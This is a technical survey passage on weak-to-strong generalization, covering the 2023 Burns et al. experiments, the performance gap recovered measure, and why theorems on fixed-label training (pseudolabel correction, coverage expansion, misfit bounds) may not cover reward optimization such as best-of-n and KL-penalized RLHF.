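# Theories of weak-to-strong generalization and whether they cover reward optimization

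## Two ways to train a strong model with a weak one

A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels often does better on the true task than the weaker model does, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. Researchers at OpenAI named it in 2023 while studying how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, a problem they expected to face later. Developers steer language models largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training then favours the kind they preferred. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones, but nobody can reliably check a million lines of complicated code, so a model that writes such code would have a supervisor weaker than itself. Superhuman models did not yet exist, so the researchers used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one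 in place of the future system.

### The 2023 experiment

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining computation spanned seven orders of magnitude. Their broadest test covered 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. They turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions, with the two answers about equally common, and followed the same steps for each.

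1. They split the training data in half and finetuned a small model on the correct labels of one half. (Finetuning is further training of a pretrained model on a particular task.) They called this model the weak supervisor. "Weak scorer" is the wider term, since such a model can supply either labels or numerical scores.
2. The weak scorer predicted the answers for the other half, which it had not seen. Its predictions were probabilities, such as 0.8 for "yes". Labels of this kind, which come from a model instead of a trusted source, are pseudolabels.
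3. They finetuned a large model, the strong student, on the second half with the pseudolabels alone. Even the decision when to stop training rested on agreement with the weak scorer and not on the correct answers.
4. They finetuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy, the strong ceiling, stands for what the large model can do with good supervision.

A test set with correct answers then gave three accuracies, which combine into one measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

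$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong student} - \text{weak scorer}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak scorer}}$$

If the weak scorer gets 70% of the test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A value of 0 means the student did no better than the weak scorer, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

A PGR above zero needs explaining because the student is trained on the weak scorer's answers, including its mistakes. With unlimited data, a student that fitted these labels perfectly would reproduce the weak scorer and have a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues proposed that a large pretrained model already represents the task well, so the weak labels only have to draw out an existing ability. On this account, the scorer's mistakes are harder for the student to learn than the correct answers. Consistent with this, they found that larger students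 agreed with the weak scorer less often on questions it got wrong.

Two further tests changed how easy the mistakes were to copy. In one, the researchers randomly flipped correct labels until the set was only as accurate as a weak model's labels, then trained a simple classifier on the internal representations of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family. The classifier was substantially more accurate than its labels. In the other, they wrote the weak scorer's label into every prompt, which made it trivial to copy. Average PGR under plain finetuning fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. The size of the effect therefore depends on the kind of errors the weak scorer makes, not only on its accuracy.

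The headline results on the language tasks date from models of 2023. A GPT-4 model finetuned on the labels of a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. The researchers then added a confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own current opinion:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's prediction for question $x$, $w(x)$ is the weak label, $\hat f(x)$ is the student's prediction rounded to yes or no, and CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target. The weight $\alpha$ rose during early training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. With this loss, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap. The paper gives a lower starting point for the widest gap it tested, between the smallest weak scorer and the largest student, where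 the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain finetuning. The weakest scorers produced almost no gain on chess puzzles, and gains were small throughout on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

The research group EleutherAI reproduced the effect on language tasks with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the weak model and Llama 3 8B as the strong one, and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets that left any room for improvement. The confidence loss helped on 16 of the 21, which is not strong enough evidence that it helps in general for models of this size. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used PGR in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* to grade research agents built on Claude, again on held-out sets of yes-or-no questions.

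### Optimizing a score

In all these experiments, the student had no influence on the questions. The weak scorer labelled each question once, and the student learned from those labels. Supervised training on such data is called fixed-label training. The final step of RLHF is reward optimization, in which the model writes outputs, a scorer rates them, and training shifts the model toward outputs that get higher ratings. Reward optimization treats the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt.

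Its simplest form, best-of-n, needs no training. The model produces n outputs for a prompt, the scorer rates each, and the user keeps the one with the highest rating. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) analyses this procedure as a policy in its own right. With n = 1 it is the starting policy, and a larger n buys a higher score at the price of moving further away from that policy. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

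$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi$ the new one. It is 0 when the two coincide and becomes large when $\pi$ often produces outputs that $\pi_0$ almost never did.

To derive the divergence for best-of-n, suppose that scores almost never tie, and let $u$ be the share of the starting policy's outputs that score below a given output $y$. For $y$ to win, the other n − 1 draws must all score lower, so selection makes $y$ about $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the winning outputs, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1000. Many papers have used this formula as if it were exact, but *Theoretical guarantees* shows that the true divergence can be arbitrarily far from it, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment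 with Memory* (2026) uses it only as an upper bound. The formula can fail when scores tie. For example, if a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, best-of-n leaves it unchanged for every n, while the formula keeps growing. The factor $n u^{n-1}$ is at most n, and this limit also holds with ties, so best-of-n never makes an output more than n times as likely as before.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes outputs, a scorer rates them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the highly rated outputs more probable. The next round uses outputs from the updated model. Without a constraint, this process can move the model far from its starting point, so developers usually subtract a KL penalty proportional to its divergence from the starting model. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a large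 $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point, while a small one gives it more freedom to increase its reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is needed because a model trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that some developers adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target.

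In theory, the penalized problem has an exact solution, which multiplies each output's probability under the starting policy by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Best-of-n and KL-penalized reinforcement learning thus have much the same effect. Both shift the starting policy's probability towards high-scoring outputs, and n or $\beta$ controls how far.

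In both kinds of training, the input $x$ is whatever the weak scorer judges, and $w(x)$ is the label or score it gives $x$. In reward optimization, $x$ is a prompt $p$ together with an output $y$.

$$\text{Fixed-label training:}\quad \min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\ell\big(f(x),\, w(x)\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{Reward optimization:}\quad \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{p,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid p)}\Big[w(p, y)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0)$$

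The loss $\ell$ measures disagreement between the student $f$ and the weak scorer, averaged over a distribution $D$ of inputs that does not depend on the student. In reward optimization, training changes the policy $\pi$, which also generates the inputs, so each improvement in the score also changes which inputs the scorer evaluates. Developers normally measure the scorer's accuracy on the reference distribution, the distribution of inputs before any optimization, and the policy begins to move away from it with the first update.

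Suppose the weak scorer is right about 999 outputs in every 1,000 and gives its highest mark to the remaining one, which is bad. Its accuracy on the reference distribution is 99.9%, and a student in fixed-label training meets the error once in a thousand examples, where the other labels easily outweigh it. With the same scorer, best-of-1000 returns a bad output whenever at least one turns up among the thousand draws, which happens for about 63% of prompts. This is an example of overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

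### The direct route and the two-stage route

A developer can use a weak scorer to train a strong model in two ways. On the direct route, the developer optimizes the strong model's outputs against the weak scorer's ratings. On the two-stage route, the developer first trains a strong reward model to predict the weak scorer's labels on a set of outputs, then optimizes the policy against the reward model's scores.

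Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two designs using a language model in place of human raters. In their two-stage version, the model chose the better of two answers, and a separate reward model learned from these preferences. In the direct version, the model rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. On a summarization task, human judges preferred the direct version's summaries 60% of the time over those from a two-stage version with a rater of the same size. The study doesn't show which version suits a weak rater, because none of its raters was smaller than the policy it trained. It does show that the direct version is practical, and this approach is still in use. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) takes its rewards directly from a language model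 that reasons before it judges, although that model is first trained as a judge.

Lee and colleagues also pointed out that the reward model becomes "stale" in the two-stage route. It is trained on outputs of the initial policy, and as the policy changes, its outputs look less and less like that training data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) defines the reward model's training data in the same way, as prompts paired with responses from a fixed reference policy.

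In the two-stage route, the strong reward model is trained on fixed labels, since the weak scorer labels the outputs once and the reward model does not control the policy that produces them. Weak-to-strong generalization could therefore make the strong reward model more accurate than the weak scorer before any optimization begins, which is an advantage of this route when the scorer is weak. A theory of fixed-label training can explain at most this gain in accuracy. It does not cover what happens once the policy is optimized to produce outputs that the strong reward model rates highly. The theory applies even less to the direct route, where no model is ever fitted to the weak labels and so there is no step at which a student could correct them.

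Burns and colleagues considered the two-stage route. They hoped that weak supervision might one day yield "superhuman reward models or safety classifiers", which developers could then use to align superhuman models. In their experiments on predicting people's preferences, they measured only the reward model's accuracy and left to future work whether reinforcement learning can safely optimize against such a model. The alignment plan in their appendix assumes that either a small amount of optimization will be enough or researchers will find a way to make the elicited abilities robust against overoptimization.

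Since then, several groups have proved theorems about the fixed-label half of the plan. For instance, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) ties the student's improvement to its misfit, the disagreement with the weak labels that remains after training. It is an open question whether any of these theorems holds when the strong model writes the inputs itself and trains to raise the weak scorer's rating of them. If none does, it is also open what a theory that covers both cases would have to contain.

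## Proofs from neighbouring inputs: pseudolabel correction and coverage expansion

Any proof that a student can beat the weak scorer must explain why the student does not copy the scorer's mistakes. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) bases its explanation on similar inputs. If most wrongly labelled inputs resemble correctly labelled ones, and the student gives similar inputs the same answer, then it can copy a wrong label only by also getting the correctly labelled neighbours wrong, which increases its disagreement with its training labels.

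They use this to prove pseudolabel correction, where the student is right on inputs the weak scorer labelled wrongly, and coverage expansion, where it does well on inputs the weak scorer left unlabelled.

### A weak scorer made of two words

Their example is a rule that judges film reviews by two words. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise abstains, giving no label. A language model can be used the same way if its developers discard the answers it is unsure of. Lang and colleagues applied the rule to the IMDb dataset, which has 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews, half of them positive. The rule covers only 6% of the reviews.

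Let $y(x)$ be the true label of a review $x$ and $w(x)$ the weak scorer's label, or $\varnothing$ if the scorer abstains. The covered set $S$ contains the reviews with a weak label, and the uncovered set $T$ contains the rest. A subscript gives the true class, 0 for negative and 1 for positive. The covered reviews in each class are split into a good part, where the weak label is right, and a bad part, where it is wrong. Three versions of a sentence from the paper show the sets for negative reviews.

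| Set | Reviews in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $S_0^{good}$ | negative, labelled negative | "Watching it was a horrible burden." |
| $S_0^{bad}$ | negative, labelled positive | "Watching it was an incredible burden." |
| $T_0$ | negative, no label | "Watching it was a burden." |

The scorer's error rate in class $i$ is the fraction of covered reviews that fall in the bad part, $\alpha_i = P(S_i^{bad} \mid S_i)$. For this rule, $\alpha_0$ is 0.11 and $\alpha_1$ is 0.33. The theorems assume that each error rate is between 0 and 1/2, so the scorer must be right about most of the reviews it labels in each class.

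Older theory does not explain how a student could improve on such a rule. Much of it assumes that labels are wrong at random, whereas the rule gives the same review the same wrong label every time. Lang and colleagues also worked out an earlier bound for rule-based labels, assuming for simplicity the same error rate $\alpha$ in both classes. That bound limits the student's error to $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$ on covered reviews and counts every uncovered review as an error. At $\alpha = 0.11$, the covered part alone is 0.39, more than three times the rule's error rate.

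Whether a student improves on the rule depends on how it represents text. Lang and colleagues trained two students on the rule's labels. One was a bag-of-words classifier, whose only input is how often each word occurs. The other was a linear classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings, which are vectors from a pretrained language model that lie close together for sentences with similar meanings. The table gives percentage accuracy on the test reviews.

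| | Covered, negative | Covered, positive | Uncovered, negative | Uncovered, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 89.5 | 67.1 | no labels | no labels |
| Bag-of-words student | 89.5 | 67.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| SentenceBERT student | 95.5 | 69.1 | 85.8 | 74.9 |

The bag-of-words student matched the rule on covered reviews and called every uncovered review negative, so it scored 50.1% overall. The SentenceBERT student scored 81.8%, and the same classifier scored 89.4% when trained on correct labels. On covered positive reviews, the SentenceBERT student's lead over the rule is smaller than the variation between training runs, so only the negative class shows clear pseudolabel correction.

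### Neighbourhoods, robustness and expansion

The neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}(x)$ is the set of inputs that count as similar to $x$. The theorems allow any symmetric definition of similarity. Lang and colleagues defined a review's neighbours as the paraphrases that a pretrained paraphrasing model can produce. A student $f$ is robust at $x$ if it gives $x$ and all of its neighbours the same label, and $R(f)$ is the set of inputs where $f$ is robust.

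Expansion describes how well two sets of inputs, $A$ and $B$, connect through neighbours. Take any subset $U$ of $B$, and let $\mathcal{N}(U)$ be all the neighbours of its members. The pair $(A, B)$ satisfies $(c, q)$-expansion if

$$P(\mathcal{N}(U) \mid A) > c\,P(U \mid B) \quad \text{whenever} \quad P(U \mid B) > q.$$

If a subset makes up a fraction $p > q$ of $B$, its neighbours must make up more than a fraction $cp$ of $A$. Smaller subsets are exempt, and a larger $c$ means that $A$ and $B$ are better connected.

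For pseudolabel correction, $B$ is the good part of a class and $A$ is the bad part. The condition has to hold only for subsets of the good part on which some student of the kind being trained is both right and robust. Lang and colleagues estimated $c$ at 0.848 for the negative reviews. At that value, if a student is right and robust on 90% of the good negative reviews, the neighbours of those reviews include at least 76% of the bad ones.

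### Why copying a mistake is costly

If the student copies the rule's incorrect positive label for "an incredible burden" and is robust there, it must also call the paraphrase "a horrible burden" positive. It then disagrees with the rule's correct negative label for the paraphrase. A student that calls both reviews negative also disagrees with one label, but that label is wrong. Correctly labelled reviews outnumber mislabelled ones, so a student that fits most of the labels will be right on most of the correctly labelled reviews, and robustness extends those right answers to their mislabelled neighbours.

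Let $\mathrm{err}(f, w \mid S_i)$ be the probability that the student and the weak scorer disagree on a covered input of class $i$, and let $\mathrm{err}(f, y \mid S_i)$ be the student's true error there. Training reduces the first quantity, and the theorem must bound the second. For brevity, the steps below treat a single class, omit its subscript and assume the student is robust everywhere. Let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of good and bad inputs, respectively, that the student gets right.

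1. A bad input may have a good neighbour that the student gets right. The student gives both the same label, and both belong to the same class, so the student is also right on the bad input. By expansion, $b \ge ca$.
2. The student disagrees with the weak scorer on every good input it gets wrong and on every bad input it gets right. Its disagreement is therefore at least $(1-\alpha)(1-a) + \alpha b$.
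3. Its true error is $(1-\alpha)(1-a) + \alpha(1-b)$. Subtracting the expression in step 2 gives

$$\mathrm{err}(f, y \mid S) \le \mathrm{err}(f, w \mid S) + \alpha(1 - 2b).$$

With $b = 0$, the right-hand side is the disagreement plus $\alpha$. This bound holds for any student and is never below the scorer's own error rate. Each bad input that the student gets right lowers the right-hand side.

The remaining step is to show that $b$ is large. Lang and colleagues require that the student disagrees with the scorer, or fails to be robust, on at most a share $(1-\alpha+3c\alpha)/4$ of the covered inputs. They also require $q < \tfrac{3}{4}(1-2\alpha)$, so that the set of good inputs the student gets right is large enough to expand. Together with steps 1 and 2, and because $\alpha$ is below one half, these conditions force $a$ to be at least 3/4, and $b$ is then at least $3c/4$. This gives the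 pseudolabel-correction theorem:

$$\mathrm{err}(f, y \mid S_i) \le \mathrm{err}(f, w \mid S_i) + \alpha_i\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha_i}{1-2\alpha_i}\,P\big(\overline{R(f)} \mid S_i\big)$$

The last term accounts for the inputs where the student is not robust, which make up a share $P(\overline{R(f)} \mid S_i)$ of $S_i$. The theorem guarantees pseudolabel correction whenever the right-hand side is below $\alpha_i$.

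A tighter version does not replace $a$ with its minimum of 3/4. With $c' = c/(1-\alpha+c\alpha)$ and a student that is robust everywhere, it reads

$$\mathrm{err}(f, y \mid S) \le \frac{\mathrm{err}(f, w \mid S) - \alpha(2c'-1)}{1 - 2c'\alpha}.$$

### The first theorem on the film reviews

Lang and colleagues measured the quantities in both formulas for the SentenceBERT student. The simple bound for the negative reviews is $0.12 + 0.11 \times (1 - 1.5 \times 0.848)$, or about 0.09. In the tighter version, $c'$ is 0.862 and the bound falls to 0.05.

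| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rule's error rate $\alpha$ | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Student's disagreement with the rule | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Expansion $c$ | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Simple bound on the true error | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Tighter bound | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Measured true error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

For negative reviews, both bounds are below the rule's error rate, and the student corrected the rule. For positive reviews, both are above it, so the theory does not guarantee correction, and the measured error shows none. The positive class also only just qualifies for the simple bound, because its disagreement of 0.29 is almost exactly the permitted maximum. The table gives the highest errors from five training runs, but the average accuracy of 95.5% reported for covered negative reviews implies an average error of 0.045, which is above the table's 0.04. The last digit of the 0.04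 is therefore not very reliable.

These figures are estimates rather than guarantees because Lang and colleagues omitted the term for inputs where the student is not robust. In the tighter version of the bound for negative reviews, that term adds about 0.23 times the share of covered reviews on which the student is not robust. The bound would therefore stay below the rule's error rate as long as that share was no more than about a quarter. The bound for positive reviews is more sensitive to this share, with a factor of about 0.65.

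The estimate of $c$ has errors in both directions. Finding the set with the worst expansion is computationally intractable, so Lang and colleagues retrained the student on five random subsets of the covered reviews and took the lowest expansion they found. A set that none of these students produced could expand less, which would make the true bound higher. They searched for neighbours with a paraphrasing model and GPT-4, which finds only some of them, so the estimate of $c$ is too low. They also prove that, for a fixed way of finding neighbours, the expansion measured on a large enough sample is unlikely to be much higher than the true value. The theory did distinguish the class with correction from the class without it, but it was tested on only one dataset and one rule.

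### When the student can copy the scorer exactly

The expansion condition excludes students that can reproduce the weak scorer perfectly. Suppose some student in the class matches every weak label on $S$. A good input and its bad neighbour have the same true label but different weak labels, so this student labels them differently and is not robust at the good input. The good inputs where it is robust therefore have no bad neighbours, and their expansion is zero.

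The bag-of-words student is an example of this, since it can reproduce the rule with a large positive weight on "incredible" and a large negative one on "horrible". The theory is also consistent with Burns and colleagues' finding that almost all the gain disappeared when they wrote the weak label into every prompt. In this theory, a more capable student is therefore not always better. A richer class of students can fit the weak labels more closely, which lowers the first term of the bound, but it may also fit the scorer's mistakes more easily, which lowers $c$. Lang and colleagues point out that in weak supervision experiments, too, richer students do better on some problems and more restricted ones on others.

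### Reviews without a label

The second theorem uses the same reasoning for inputs that played no part in training. Let $m$ be the share of uncovered inputs in a class that the student gets wrong, and assume again that it is robust everywhere. If it is wrong on "a burden", it is also wrong on "a horrible burden", where the weak label is right, and so it disagrees with the scorer. If it is right on "a burden", it is also right on "an incredible burden", where the weak label is wrong, and it disagrees there too. With expansion $c$ from the uncovered set to both the good and the bad part, its total disagreement is at least

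$$c(1-\alpha)\,m + c\alpha\,(1-m).$$

The good part is larger than the bad part, so wrong answers on uncovered inputs cause more disagreement than right ones. Low disagreement therefore means few mistakes. Solving for $m$, and adding the terms for small sets and for inputs where the student is not robust, gives the coverage-expansion theorem:

$$\mathrm{err}(f, y \mid T_i) \le \left(1 + \frac{\alpha_i}{1-2\alpha_i}\right)P\big(\overline{R(f)} \mid T_i\big) + \max\left(q,\; \frac{\mathrm{err}(f, w \mid S_i) - c\alpha_i}{c(1-2\alpha_i)}\right)$$

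The coverage expansion result applies when $\mathrm{err}(f, w \mid S_i) + P(\overline{R(f)} \mid T_i) < c(1-q-\alpha_i)$, that is, when the student fits the weak labels well and is robust on most uncovered inputs.

In the best case, where $c = 1$, $q = 0$ and the student is robust everywhere, the bound becomes $(\mathrm{err}(f, w \mid S_i) - \alpha_i)/(1-2\alpha_i)$. Blum and Mitchell proved this formula in 1998 for co-training, a method in which each input has two descriptions that are independent once the true label is known. The weak scorer uses one description and the student uses the other. A student that disagrees with the scorer exactly as often as the scorer is wrong makes no mistakes, because it disagrees only where the scorer is wrong.

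For the reviews, Lang and colleagues used a version that allows a different expansion to each part, $c_1$ to the good part and $c_2$ to the bad part. The fraction in the theorem becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{err}(f, w \mid S_i) - c_2\alpha_i}{c_1 - (c_1+c_2)\alpha_i}.$$

On negative reviews, the measured expansions were $c_1 = 0.16$ and $c_2 = 0.98$, the resulting bound on the error was 0.37, and the highest error in five runs was 0.16. On positive reviews, the expansions were 0.75 and 0.55, the bound was 0.33 and the highest error was 0.29. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5. The rule labelled 6% of the reviews, and the theory gives a useful error bound for the other 94%, though the bound again leaves out the term for inputs where the student is not robust.

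The bound for negative reviews is fragile because its denominator is only about 0.035. One extra percentage point of disagreement with the rule would raise the bound by almost 0.3. The connection to mislabelled reviews is also essential for a useful bound. Lang and colleagues prove a weaker theorem that needs expansion only to the good part, with $\mathrm{err}(f, w \mid S_i)/(c(1-\alpha_i))$ as its main term. With the measured values, this term is 0.84 for negative reviews and 0.58 for positive ones, both worse than guessing.

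### Students that are robust only on average

Robustness as defined so far is a strict condition, because a single neighbour with a different label breaks it. Neural networks often have adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that flip the answer, so some inputs could fail the condition even when the student labels nearly all their other neighbours correctly. The students in Burns and colleagues' experiments had no special training against such changes and still improved on their scorers.

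Lang and colleagues therefore relax the condition. A student is $\eta$-robust at $x$ if a randomly chosen neighbour gets a different label with probability at most $\eta$. Let $\gamma$ be the average probability that the student gives an input and a random neighbour different labels. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs where the student is not $\eta$-robust is at most $\gamma/\eta$. For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.02 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the share is at most 20%. A 20% share would raise the tighter bound for the negative reviews from 0.05 to just under 0.10, which is still slightly below the rule's error rate if the expansion stays the same.

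In return, the data must satisfy a stronger form of expansion. Lang and colleagues connect every pair of neighbours in a graph and weight each connection by the product of the two inputs' probabilities. A set's neighbourhood must remain large even after losing a share $\eta$ of the set's connection weight. This excludes sets that reach many inputs only through a few improbable paraphrases. With these two changes, both theorems hold in the same form.

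### Earlier and later results

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) had already used expansion to study models trained on an earlier model's predictions. It assumes that every set of inputs in a class has a neighbourhood larger than itself. Lang and colleagues adapted its main theorem and found that it requires the scorer to be wrong or abstain on less than a third of each class, which excludes a rule that labels only 6% of the reviews. A variant restricted to covered reviews requires an expansion above $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ from mislabelled reviews to correctly labelled ones. For positive reviews the threshold is 0.49, but the measured expansion was 0.32. Lang and colleagues' own theorem uses expansion in the opposite direction, from correctly labelled reviews to mislabelled ones. It applies with any positive expansion, although a small amount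 gives a weak bound.

None of this explains why real data should satisfy expansion. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) offers a mechanism based on overlap points, which are inputs that contain both an easy pattern that the weak model can use and a hard pattern that only the strong model can learn. The weak model uses the easy pattern to label these points well, and the strong model learns the hard pattern from them. The paper derives expansion and pseudolabel correction from this mechanism, so the number of overlap points in the data affects how much the strong model can gain.

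Other assumptions about the data lead to a less favourable result. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) models a language model's answers as depending on hidden concepts. In that framework, plain training on weak labels gives a biased estimate of the target function, while a different procedure converges to the right function as the number of samples grows. More weakly labelled data therefore cannot always remove the student's remaining error. This is consistent with the expansion theorems, which limit the error without bringing it to zero.

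These theorems all cover classification, but RLHF needs a model that predicts reward. Lang and colleagues leave reward modelling to future work. *DC-W2S* (2026) applies similar ideas to process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. It bounds a model's worst error over the neighbours of a step but keeps the original step's label fixed, so the policy still doesn't influence the inputs.

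### What the proof takes as given

The theorems of Lang and colleagues assume five conditions. All five are plausible in fixed-label training, but several are doubtful in reward optimization.

- One distribution throughout. The error rate, the expansion and the student's final error all refer to the same distribution of inputs. This leaves open how the weak scorer itself learned the task. In the experiments of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), strong students rarely gained as much when the weak model had learned from a different distribution. In the theorems, such a shift can only appear as a higher error rate or lower expansion.
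- A fixed weak scorer. It gives each input one label, or none, and the student's behaviour doesn't change that label.
- An error rate below one half in each class, among the inputs that the scorer labels.
- Populated neighbourhoods. Enough of the mislabelled inputs must have correctly labelled neighbours of the same class, and those neighbours must have enough probability under the distribution to affect the student's training.
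- A robust student. Ordinary training on weak labels does not enforce robustness, and it is hard to measure in large models. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) had to approximate it for Llama 3 by estimating how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input, because an exact calculation is intractable.

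## Proofs from disagreement: bounds based on misfit

The expansion proofs depend on how inputs resemble each other, while the proof by Charikar and colleagues depends on which functions the student can learn. If the student can represent the truth but not some of the weak scorer's mistakes, even its best fit to the weak labels will disagree with some of them. The amount of disagreement is called the misfit. Charikar and colleagues prove that the student's error is lower than the scorer's by at least the misfit.

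### A student with a fixed representation

The theorem divides a pretrained model into a representation, which turns each input into a list of numerical features, and a final layer, which computes the prediction from those features. Training on weak labels changes only the final layer. The task is regression, meaning that the model predicts a number, such as a quality score. For two functions $f$ and $g$, the distance is the average squared difference over the input distribution $D$:

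$$d(f, g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]$$

Let $V$ be the set of functions the student can reach by changing its final layer, $w$ the weak scorer and $y$ the truth. The trained student $s$ is the function in $V$ closest to $w$. The theorem needs two further assumptions.

- $V$ is convex, so any weighted average of two functions in $V$ is also in $V$. Linear final layers satisfy this, because averaging two sets of weights gives another valid set.
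- The student can represent the truth, so $y$ is in $V$. This assumption is called realizability.

The weak scorer can be any function at all. Under these assumptions,

$$d(s, y) \le d(w, y) - d(s, w).$$

The left side is the student's true error, $d(w,y)$ is the scorer's true error and $d(s,w)$ is the misfit.

An example with two equally likely inputs illustrates the theorem. The true values are (1, 0), and the weak scorer gives (0.6, 0.7). The student has a single feature, which is 1 on the first input and 0 on the second, so it can learn any function that is zero on the second input. Of these, (0.6, 0) is the closest to the weak labels.

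| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Weak scorer's error | (0.4² + 0.7²)/2 | 0.325 |
| Misfit | (0² + 0.7²)/2 | 0.245 |
| Student's error | (0.4² + 0²)/2 | 0.080 |

The scorer's error on the second input disappears because the student cannot represent it, but the error on the first input remains in full.

### The proof

The proof compares the trained student with functions slightly closer to the truth.

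1. Move the student a fraction $t$ of the way towards the truth, to $s + t(y - s)$, with $t$ between 0 and 1. Both $s$ and $y$ are in $V$, so by convexity the new function is too.
2. No function in $V$ is closer to $w$ than $s$ is, so the move cannot reduce the distance to $w$. Expanding the square gives
$$2t\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-s)(s-w)\big] + t^2\, d(s, y) \ge 0.$$
3. Dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero leaves $\mathbb{E}[(y-s)(s-w)] \ge 0$.
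4. Since $y - w = (y - s) + (s - w)$, the scorer's error is
$$d(w, y) = d(s, y) + d(s, w) + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-s)(s-w)\big] \ge d(s, y) + d(s, w),$$
which rearranges to the theorem.

In geometric terms, $s$ is the projection of $w$ onto $V$, and step 4 is a form of Pythagoras' theorem. If $V$ is a linear space, as in the example, the student can also move away from the truth without leaving $V$, so the expectation in step 3 is zero and the gain equals the misfit. Otherwise the gain can be larger. For example, if the student's first value had to lie between 0.8 and 1, the student would learn (0.8, 0) and have an error of 0.02, while the theorem's upper bound is 0.06.

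Step 2 is valid only for the closest fit. A student that stopped training at (0, 0) would disagree with the scorer more, by 0.425, but its error would be 0.5, worse than the scorer's. The closest-fit requirement also reconciles the theorem with the bounds of Lang and colleagues, where disagreement counts against the student. In both theories training should reduce disagreement, and the misfit is the disagreement that training cannot remove.

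### When the student cannot represent the truth

A real student sees a limited number of examples, and no final layer reproduces the truth exactly. Charikar and colleagues prove a second version for this case. Let $\varepsilon$ be the distance from the truth to the closest function in $V$, and let $\hat s$ be the student that best fits the weak labels on $n$ independent inputs. If all functions are bounded, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

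$$d(\hat s, y) \le d(w, y) - d(\hat s, w) + O(\sqrt{\varepsilon}) + O\!\left(\frac{C}{n}\right)^{1/4} + O\!\left(\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $C$ measures the complexity of the student's final layers. The convexity assumption stays.

The proof applies the projection argument to the best function in $V$, then uses the triangle inequality to replace that function with the truth, which adds the term in $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The sampling terms shrink slowly because the argument takes a square root twice. The loss on $n$ examples differs from the true loss by roughly $1/\sqrt n$, which bounds the squared distance between $\hat s$ and the ideal student. The effect on the error depends on the distance rather than its square, so halving these terms takes 16 times as many examples.

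The $\sqrt\varepsilon$ term can outweigh the misfit. If the true value of the second input in the two-input example is not zero, the weak labels, the student and the misfit all stay the same.

| True value of second input | $\varepsilon$ | Scorer's error | Student's error | Gain | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.080 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.205 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.245 |
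| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.205 | −0.105 | 0.245 |

In the last row the student is worse than the scorer, because the information it discards is mostly correct.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, turn the inequality into an exact identity for students whose learnable functions form a linear space. Let $r = w - s$ be the part of the weak labels that the student does not absorb. Then

$$d(w, y) - d(s, y) = d(s, w) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[y(x)\, r(x)\big].$$

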